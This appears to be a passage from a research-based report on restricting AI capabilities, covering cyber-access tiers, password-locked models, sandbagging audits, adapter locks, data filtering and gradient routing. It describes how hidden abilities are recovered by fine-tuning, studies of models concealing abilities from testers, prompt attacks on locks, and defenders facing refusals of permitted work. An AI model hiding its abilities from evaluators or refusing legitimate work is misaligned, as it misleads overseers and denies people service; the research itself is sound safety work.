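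Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic thinks the true figure is much higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

A head start helps defenders little if the flaws are still there when it ends, and far fewer fixes than findings are visible. Todd cites Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who analyzed 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which showed fixes for 202 of them. These findings come from a different dataset from the partners' 129,000, and fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the overall repair rate is unknown. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet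 reduced cyber risk enough.

Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws so far. Garrity found that they had used two of 300 that Anthropic or Glasswing discovered. This low rate shouldn't be credited to the access tiers, since attackers exploited AI-discovered flaws overall at a similar rate to vulnerabilities in general.

The head start also depends on how good the alternatives are. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away can therefore often get an answer elsewhere. That answer may not be as good as one from Mythos, and the tiers are most useful while it is worse.

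### The missing numbers

The help pages for the two programmes don't give the number of applicants, the approval rate, or the number of customers who lost access for abuse. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is.

There is also little evidence on how often legitimate work is wrongly blocked. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI said that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic warns that even approved customers may find some permitted work blocked. None of these sources gives the share of legitimate requests that fail, which a security team would want to know before depending on a model in an emergency.

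### Who gets left out, and who decides

The vetting is easier for established organisations. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single recognised proof, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or similar document. A new company with excellent testers would probably have to wait, unless it was credited with discovering a flaw. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access.

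Anthropic replies in part that Defense Access is open to individuals and quick to get. It also offers free scans to open-source projects and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them. This is a good answer for a volunteer who wants to fix a program, but not for a freelance tester whose job is writing exploits.

Another objection is that the person using the model may not be the person the provider vetted. Both companies have made logins harder to share or steal. Since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Anthropic limits the higher tiers to the team named in the application. From 15 December it will stop Defense Access customers from using API keys, the codes that let a program log in by itself. These measures don't stop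 an authorised employee from passing on the model's answers.

A harder problem is that the provider judges its own customers. It earns money from the people it approves, so it has some reason to be lenient, and it could turn away a competitor. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's risk framework "governs capability" but not "who gets the keys". Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the help page doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

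Honest reviewers could also easily disagree about some of the criteria, even though the concerns behind them are reasonable. In an October version of its help page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considered whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access.

OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access, but this addresses the worry that money can buy access only if outsiders trust the company to follow its policy. Anthropic shares its most sensitive decisions with the US government, and when it launched Glasswing it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI still handle applications for access themselves.

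### Why revocation is easy

Access tiers give much the same answers to the five questions from the start as the account permission in the hospital example. The provider uses the account as a proxy for a person's identity and purpose. It also runs the check and holds the key, although a customer's administrators can usually decide which employees can use it.

The published rules mostly default to restricting access. OpenAI leaves the extra abilities off by default, even after approval, and so does Anthropic for organisations on its Enterprise plan or developer console. On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, they turn on automatically once the company approves the customer. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit, so one extra login could interrupt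 a whole team's work. Neither company's help page covers what happens during an outage of the classifiers themselves.

A provider can easily revoke access because it only has to change its own records, without finding a device or waiting for a licence to expire. It can also reduce a customer's access without ending it, for example by moving a firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access. OpenAI can withdraw a model from every customer at once, and it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027.

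Knowing when to revoke access is the difficult part. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and requires human review of warnings from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. But Anthropic lets some organisations with an exemption use the programme without any data retention. It could cut them off just as quickly, but would have less evidence of any misuse.

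## Suppressed capabilities: locks that leave the ability in the model

Access tiers mostly depend on software around the model. A vendor can also train a restriction into the model itself, so that it behaves differently for people who have a key. The locked ability is then a *suppressed capability*. It remains in the weights, but the vendor has trained the model not to show it without the key.

The password-locked models described earlier possess an ability without exhibiting it by default. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as exhibiting an ability if it gives high-quality answers to a representative set of requests, and as possessing it if some reasonable prompt would produce those answers, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, it can tell the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include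 a French–English dictionary, because the model could then look the words up.

It is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. One successful prompt shows that the ability is there, but many failed prompts may only mean that nobody has tried the right one.

Without the key, a locked model can either refuse a request or give a poor answer. A refusal lets customers know there is something to unlock, while a poor answer leaves them to assume the model can't do better. A vendor selling a feature would therefore normally want the model to refuse. Poor answers are more useful for studying whether a model could hide an ability from its testers.

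### Password-locked models

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would reveal an ability that ordinary prompts missed, a problem they compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. Few real cases of hidden abilities were available to study, so they made their own by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Using the password, they could measure how well each model performed with the ability unlocked, and then compare that with how much of the ability other methods recovered without it.

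They used models with about 7 billion weights and four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On most of these tasks, the locked model imitated a weaker model with only 1 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

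On the three tasks with longer answers, a single example often restored most of the suppressed ability, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter multiple-choice answer carries much less information than a worked solution.

One example can't teach a model to program. The ability must already have been in the weights, and the extra training only changed whether the model showed it. This is the basic weakness of suppression as a lock on a model that users can retrain. Users only have to undo the suppression, which spares them the potentially huge expense of rebuilding the ability.

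When Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password, fine-tuning on one subject still usually unlocked the others. If a vendor sold coding and maths under different passwords, a customer who had the weights might therefore unlock both by fine-tuning the model on either one.

Fine-tuning didn't always work so well:

- **Poor examples.** When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level with the password, however many there were.
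- **The wrong subject.** Fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the ones that had.
- **No examples at all.** Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. A model that had learned to produce random text gave them nothing to reward.
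- **An earlier lock.** In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it afterwards. They still unlocked eventually.

The third result suggests that a lock that makes the model produce gibberish could be harder to undo by trial and error than one that makes it give mediocre answers. But a user with a few good examples wouldn't need trial and error.

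These 2024 experiments are now a historical baseline, and their models were small even then. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) password-locked a model with 70 billion weights so that, without the password, it imitated one with 8 billion. Both of their main locked models regained full performance on a task after fine-tuning on one correct example of it. Training on tasks the lock didn't affect did not restore performance, and neither did training the model not to refuse.

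Somebody trying to undo the lock therefore needs a good example of the locked task itself. Such examples are easy to find for coding or maths. They might be harder to find for an ability that few people have, although one is enough. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked abilities may be easier to recover than other hidden abilities, so their result doesn't prove that every suppressed capability would return as quickly.

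In their main experiment, one team hid abilities in some of five models and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly when it couldn't train the models, and two when it could. At one point it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but the one it picked had a lock in it. A regulator could make the same mistake with an open-weight model, approving it as harmless because nobody had the key. The first user to fine-tune it on the right task might then discover the ability.

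### A credential for an area of knowledge

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar mechanism for access control. They wanted doctors, for instance, to get detailed medical answers from a model that refused the same questions from the public. The name comes from *sudo*, a command that lets a user run a program with an administrator's rights.

The key in SudoLM is a string of ten random tokens (words or pieces of words). An authorised user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's own message. Without the key, the model refuses questions on the locked subject but still answers questions on other subjects.

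Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of lock, one on medicine as a whole and one on facts about particular people. To test the lock on personal facts, they taught the models facts about 200 fictional authors and then locked the facts about 10% of those authors. The locks did little damage to the models' other abilities. With the medical lock, the MMLU score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model fell from 65.2% to 63.9%. With the key, its medical answers were about as good as those of a model that had the same medical training and no lock.

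The medical lock was also accurate. The Llama 3 model answered every question it should have answered and, judging by the reported scores, about one in 200 of those it should have refused.

The lock on individual authors was leakier than its scores make it appear. For the same model, Liu and colleagues report that 98.88% of the answers it gave were permitted and that it answered 95.3% of the questions it should have. The first figure is high partly because most of the test questions were ones the model was supposed to answer. The scores are consistent with a test of 4,000 such questions and 400 that it should have refused. The model would then have given about 3,812 permitted answers and 43 forbidden ones, answering roughly one locked question in nine without the key. A larger Llama 2 model answered only about one in 80.

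The ten-token key is impractical to guess because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible keys. When Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys of various lengths, the models refused every locked question. It is unclear why they refused more reliably with a wrong key than the Llama 3 model did with no key.

A stolen key is a greater danger, as with any password in a prompt. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so a hospital couldn't revoke one doctor's access without changing everyone's key and retraining the model. Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM against guessed keys but not against fine-tuning. SudoLM relies on the same kind of learned association as a password-locked model, so there is little reason to expect it to survive fine-tuning any better.

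### Adding a second safeguard

In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues tried to make a password lock harder to undo by adding *circuit breaking*. An ordinary password lock trains the model only to answer differently when the password is missing. Circuit breaking also trains the model to change its internal activity.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter and colleagues found that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

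Later tests on the same locked models gave less clear results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, fine-tuned the models on a small number of correct answers and repeated each test five times. The table shows the models' average accuracy after fine-tuning. Unlike the *base* version of the model, Mistral, the *instruct* version was trained as a chat assistant.

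| Locked model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After retraining only selected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Base, password only | 28% | 52% |
| Base, password and circuit breaking | 58% | 57% |
| Instruct, password only | 18% | 52% |
| Instruct, password and circuit breaking | 29% | 39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked better on the models with the second safeguard, although the safeguard was meant to make it work less well. Fine-tuning recovered little from the models with only a password. The type of test may explain why one example was enough in other studies. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples. The results also varied a lot between runs, by around 17 percentage points for the base model with only a password. An attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result, so the low averages shouldn't reassure a vendor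 much.

Circuit breaking was more useful against edits to a model's internal activity as it runs, although retraining could still recover the ability. Le and colleagues used such edits, which don't change any weights, to recover 94% to 101% of the hidden performance of 11 password-locked models. The same approach couldn't restore coherent writing in a model with circuit breaking.

### Locket: a lock for paid features

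He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, designed a lock for a commercial problem. Chatbot companies usually sell subscriptions to a whole model, and He, Duddu and Asokan thought that some would rather charge separately for features such as maths or coding. They set four requirements for a lock that could support this:

1. It must make the model refuse requests for features that a customer hasn't paid for.
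2. The features that the customer has paid for must work as well as they would without the lock.
3. It must resist manipulative prompts and the sharing of passwords.
4. It must be able to handle many features and customers.

Password locks fail the third requirement because customers can share a password, and He and colleagues argue that no earlier method met all four.

Locket locks each feature with an *adapter* instead of a password. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that the provider trains to make the model refuse requests for that feature. The main model stays unchanged. When a customer logs in, the provider's software looks up what the account has paid for and attaches the adapters for everything else. If a customer has bought maths but not database queries, the software attaches the database adapter, and the model solves equations but refuses to write queries.

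Buying a feature therefore removes a lock from the model, whereas a withheld module adds an ability. If a fault stops Locket's adapters from attaching, the customer gets the complete model, so the lock fails open unless the provider's software also blocks the session. This failure would matter most for dangerous features, which He and colleagues suggest the method could also lock.

### Merging adapters without making the model refuse everything

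If a customer hasn't paid for several features, their model needs several adapters at once. The obvious way to combine them, adding together their changes to the weights, can make the model refuse everything, because every adapter pushes it towards refusing and the pushes add up. In early tests, the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry" over and over.

He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the strength of the combined adapter. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and an adapter changes the weights in many of them. Its strength in one layer, called the *spectral norm*, is the most that its changes can stretch any signal passing through. For each layer, Locket sets a cap at some fraction of the strongest single adapter's strength and scales the combined adapter down if it exceeds the cap.

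Suppose two adapters have strengths of 2 and 3 in one layer, and the provider sets the fraction at 0.8. The cap is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the two adapters together have a strength of 4, Locket multiplies their combined changes by 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. Setting the fraction too low lets locked features through, and setting it too high brings back the unwanted refusals.

Most of the standard merging methods that He and colleagues tried failed in one of these two ways. Several left the model unable to answer any questions on the one feature that was supposed to stay open.

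### How well Locket worked

He and colleagues tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The features they locked were maths, SQL database queries, summaries, and general knowledge as measured by MMLU. In the main tests, the models refused 100% of ordinary requests for locked features, whether one feature was locked or all four.

They also built their own version of Hofstätter and colleagues' double lock, with a password and circuit breaking, and compared it with Locket on a maths model. The table gives scores out of 100. A locked feature should score zero, and the others should score about the same as they do with no lock.

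| Feature | No lock | Double lock on maths | Double lock on maths and SQL | Locket on maths | Locket on maths and SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL | 93 | 93 | 47 | 95 | 0 |
| Summaries | 23 | 23 | 28 | 23 | 24 |
| General knowledge | 53 | 38 | 43 | 51 | 53 |

The double lock worked when maths was the only locked capability, although it damaged the model's general knowledge. When He and colleagues also locked SQL, the maths lock almost completely disappeared. Each new lock of this kind retrains the same weights, so it can overwrite an earlier one. Locket avoids that problem by leaving the main model unchanged and keeping each lock in its own adapter.

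He and colleagues report that Locket reduced usefulness by at most 7%, by which they mean 7 points on the test. The largest loss came when they locked SQL and general knowledge on a Llama 3 model, and its maths score fell from 28 to 21. A customer who had paid for maths would have lost a quarter of the model's maths performance. This probably happened because MMLU includes maths questions, so an adapter that locks general knowledge also teaches the model to refuse some maths. Most other losses were much smaller, and some scores rose slightly.

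To test resistance to manipulative prompts, He and colleagues used four known types of attack. Against an ordinary password lock, the attacks succeeded between 12% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, the feature and the method. Against Locket, they succeeded at most 5% of the time. (The figure in the paper's summary is less than 5%, but a few results were exactly 5%.) An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no typical refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable", so some successes may have been useless answers.

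For a paid feature, 5% is excellent. As with software licences, the same rate would be much less reassuring for a dangerous ability.

### Four adapters instead of 15 models

Locket's main advantage over training a separate model for each kind of customer is that it needs far fewer components. With four features, a provider could lock 15 different combinations (4 single features, 6 pairs, 4 sets of three, and all four together). Training separate models would mean one for each combination, while customers who have paid for everything could use the original. Locket covers all 15 with four adapters.

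In general, *N* features require either 2^*N* − 1 separate models or *N* adapters. Five features would require 31 models or five adapters, and ten would require 1,023 models or ten adapters. Each adapter is less than 2% of the size of the main model, and attaching one takes about a second at the start of a session.

The saving is real, but the argument leaves out the work of tuning. He and his colleagues chose the strength cap separately for different combinations of features, so a provider might still have to tune up to 15 settings. This is much less work than training 15 models, since they tuned on only 100 sample questions from each test, but the number of settings doubles with every new feature.

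He and colleagues also claim that filters in front of the model would need a separate version for each combination of features. This is less convincing, because a provider could train one filter per feature and switch on only the ones a customer needs. Anthropic already separates its biology and cybersecurity safeguards in much this way.

Locket also worked less well with more features. He and colleagues extended the test to eight features by replacing general knowledge with law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy. With seven features locked, the model still answered 6% to 11% of questions correctly in four of the locked subjects. Its score in philosophy, the only unlocked subject, fell from 49 to 34. These subjects are hard to separate because they overlap, but many features that a company might want to sell also overlap.

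### Locket needs a hosted model

Locket assumes that customers can send prompts to the model but can't access its weights. He et al. acknowledge that users who have the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning, as earlier studies had shown. Someone with Locket's main model might not even need fine-tuning, because the model is complete without its adapters.

The provider therefore still needs an account check to decide which adapters to attach. As with an access tier, the provider can easily revoke access, but customers can share a login.

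Hosting might not protect the lock if the provider also sells fine-tuning on the same model, and He and colleagues tested Locket only against customers who send prompts.

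## Absent capabilities: keeping the ability out of the user's copy

Locket's main model contains every ability it locks, so the provider can't safely share a copy of it. A vendor that wants to publish weights needs to leave the restricted ability out of the published copy. An *absent capability* is one that the user's copy never learned, or one that the vendor took out by removing the component that carried it before handing over the weights.

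Anyone with the weights and suitable text can still teach a model a missing subject, as they could any other. But this should take more data than restoring a suppressed ability. One example was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, while restoring an absent ability should take about as much data as teaching a model that never had it.

### Leaving a subject out of training

*Data filtering* removes documents about a subject before training begins. Researchers use it as the standard for judging other ways of removing an ability, because knowledge the model never learned can't remain hidden in it.

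O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

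O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, the safeguard that some researchers have added to password locks.

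That result is impressive compared with other safeguards, but the obstacle is small in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

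Finding that text may be the harder part. The biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But the protection then depends on the information being scarce, and some of it isn't. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

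A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. This is a weakness in a published model, because a user can connect it to a search tool. It could be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users, making access to the database the unlock key.

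Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on habits. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make a model easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise knowledge from a small share of documents, which isn't true of rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

### How good is the standard?

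Removing whole documents can miss fragments in otherwise harmless documents that teach a model the unwanted ability. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

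The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Filtering had a smaller advantage under fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared it with *unlearning*, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

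*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found document filtering even weaker. Its filtered model, with about 1 billion weights, caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. That is about 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right answers, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next token in medical papers. A model can probably improve at that fairly quickly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. A vendor who wants to know how long a filter will keep working should therefore test the ability itself, not just how well the model predicts text about it.

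Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. On medical questions, it kept its advantage over document filtering to the end of a longer fine-tuning test, but a model with token filtering had caught up by then.

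This method falls between absence and suppression, because the vendor does show the model medical text, but only to train it away from the subject. Even a model that knows nothing about a subject may still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving out data removes the information in it but does not determine how easily the model can learn the subject later.

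### Steering a subject into a removable part

Filtering is expensive for a vendor with several kinds of customer, because the vendor must train a separate model from scratch for each set of permissions. A cheaper approach is to train one model on all the data, but concentrate its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part that the vendor can remove.

After each batch of text, a training algorithm calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors. These adjustments follow the *gradient*. *Gradient routing* uses labels on the text to limit which weights can change. For text labeled "biology", for instance, the algorithm might adjust only a small group of weights reserved for biology.

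In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method on a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and set those weights to zero after training. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology articles. It took 85 or 92 million tokens for models trained on filtered data, depending on how strict the filter was, and 13 million for a model that had undergone unlearning. The removable part therefore gave about the same protection as filtering in this test, although the method made training roughly 5% less efficient.

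Gradient routing also works better when labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, so any of the weights could learn from them. After they removed the Spanish part of the model, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

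Shilov and colleagues attribute this to *absorption*. Once labelled examples have made one part of the model good at Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that same part.

### GRAM: one core and a module for each subject

For the removable modules in the hospital example, Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. They call the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model has a large *core* network for general knowledge alongside the small subject modules. With *N* networks in total, the layer computes:

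*h*_out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the list of numbers entering this part of the layer, and *h*_out is the list leaving it. *E*₁ is the core, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its network is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so *m*₁ is always 1.

Suppose *E*₂ to *E*₅ hold knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, respectively. For a customer approved only for cybersecurity, the provider sets *m*₃ to 1 and *m*₂, *m*₄ and *m*₅ to 0. The layer then computes *E*₁(*h*_in) + *E*₃(*h*_in), so the other three modules have no effect on the answer.

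The text's label controls the training:

- **On a batch about a restricted subject**, the core and the matching module both run. The module always learns from the batch. The core and the rest of the shared network learn from it only some of the time, half the time in the main test.
- **On a general batch**, the core always runs and learns. Occasionally a random module runs and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules switched on.

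The core therefore learns from some of the restricted text, unlike a filtered model. Roland and colleagues could have prevented this, but the model would have done worse on the permitted subjects, because a module works better if the core has learned some of the basics. A capability can be called absent under GRAM only if little restricted knowledge ends up in the core, which has to be measured.

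### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each model's ability by how well it predicts text on a subject. Their *compute ratio* is the amount of training an ordinary model, taught everything, would need to predict that text equally well, as a share of its full training.

For example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000 steps. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6. The ratio should be about 1 for a permitted subject and as low as possible for a restricted one.

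Errors fall more and more slowly during training, so a small difference in error can represent a lot of training compute. If error were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a model with 5% more error would have a compute ratio of 1.05^−10, or about 0.61, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the ability.

GRAM's scores on restricted subjects don't fall to zero, because general English helps a model predict any English text. Even a perfectly filtered model can guess many of the words in a virology paper. The fairest test of GRAM is therefore whether its scores on the restricted subjects match a filtered model's.

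### Four subjects in one training run

The main test used models with 800 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49.2 million weights, about 6% of the ordinary model's size.

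The comparison covered five sets of permissions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. On average, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, permitted subjects and restricted subjects. For example, virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 when its module was on.

Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions. GRAM produced them all in one run that used as much computing as training one ordinary model, a fifth of what filtering needed. The difference could be larger in practice, because four modules allow 16 combinations. Performance on the permitted subjects held up when Roland and colleagues switched on several modules together.

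Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method than GRAM. They trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each restricted subject. With one adapter switched on, the model did nearly as well as with GRAM, but switching on all four at once made it worse at every subject. A vendor whose customers each need only one restricted subject might therefore prefer adapters, since GRAM would make training much more complex.

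### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between permitted and restricted subjects widened as the models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while larger ones learn more specialised knowledge that a restricted model has no chance to learn.

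The trend is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. They also changed part of the training procedure at 5 billion, which made GRAM's score on permitted virology unusually high. Leading commercial models are much larger and go through extensive further training to become useful assistants. Nobody knows whether that training would keep the subjects separate or mix them again.

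### What if half the labels are missing?

The main test assumed that every document had a correct label, which would be unrealistic for text collected from the web. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering, they treated all the unlabelled text as general, so the model learned from any restricted documents in it. With GRAM, the core and every module learned from the unlabelled text.

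With every restricted subject turned off, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on those subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The lower ratio means GRAM removed considerably more of the restricted knowledge. It did slightly worse on general text, with 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains this, as in the Spanish test, although Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed it.

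This may be GRAM's most useful result, since vendors will always miss some documents. But the missing labels were spread over all the data, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a dangerous method described in unusual language. Training on the labelled examples might not lead a module to absorb those.

### GRAM's small fine-tuning test

Roland and colleagues tested whether users could restore a missing subject by fine-tuning each 800-million-weight model on 512 passages from that subject, about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the same training mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method.

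In a smaller experiment with children's stories, fine-tuning raised GRAM's average compute ratio on the restricted topics from 0.77 to 0.86, and filtering's from 0.78 to 0.87. The unlearned model's ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery.

The main test modelled an attacker with very little data. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text in their fine-tuning test. Roland and colleagues expect that substantially more data or computing power would partly restore the missing subjects, even in filtered models.

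Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but every model was fine-tuned on the same 0.5 million tokens. That was about 22% of the virology text used to train an ordinary 50-million-weight model, but only 0.2% of that used for a 5-billion-weight one. A serious attacker would use more text on a larger model, so the test doesn't show that larger models would be harder to retrain in practice.

### Tiered Language Models: present but scrambled

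GRAM keeps an ability out of a published model only if the vendor withholds the module for that ability. *Tiered Language Models*, by El Feghali and colleagues, proposes a design in which the vendor can publish every weight, because the unlock key is only a list of which weights to rearrange. The list covers about 5% of the model, and the same file can be used in its public arrangement or in the one the key produces.

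Rearranging an ordinary model's weights would ruin it, so both arrangements have to be part of the training from the start. The process has two stages:

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which teaches the public one to rely on the other 95%.
2. The vendor freezes the 95% and trains only the swappable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public model's behaviour.

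El Feghali and colleagues trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million weights. The larger one learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement showed no improvement. In a separate instruction-following test, it won more than 85% of comparisons when unlocked with the key and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, which it recalled perfectly with the key and not at all without it.

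Running the keyed arrangement on every training step would roughly double the computation, but running it on every twentieth step added only about 5%. In another test, the smaller model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to predict public text equally well. The method can also support several levels of access, with each key unlocking everything below it. A small three-level model learned German, then Turkish, then Spanish without losing the earlier languages.

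The locked capability in these models is hard to classify as either suppressed or absent. The published file contains everything the Spanish ability needs except the arrangement, so by a strict definition the ability is suppressed. But to a user without the key, it may be as inaccessible as the contents of an encrypted document. That comparison holds only if nobody can recover the arrangement from the weights, which El Feghali and colleagues have not proved.

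Stealing half the key would reveal very little, because in El Feghali and colleagues' tests the model recalled almost none of the biographies until the user had more than 90% of the key. But training left traces that let a simple statistical check partly identify which weights belonged to the secret set, though not how to rearrange them. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks might combine such traces with other clues.

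### Did the secret survive fine-tuning?

El Feghali and colleagues also tested an attacker who had half the biographies but no key. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on 200 biographies and then asked about the other 200. The model learned the first group perfectly but recalled none of the second, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never encountered any of the biographies did the same.

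Learning some of the secrets didn't release the rest, but the secrets were arbitrary facts. Knowing that an invented person called Anna is a dentist who likes chess doesn't help anyone guess the salary of another invented person called Boris. Skills are different because practice on one programming problem can help with the next. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning could restore a skill.

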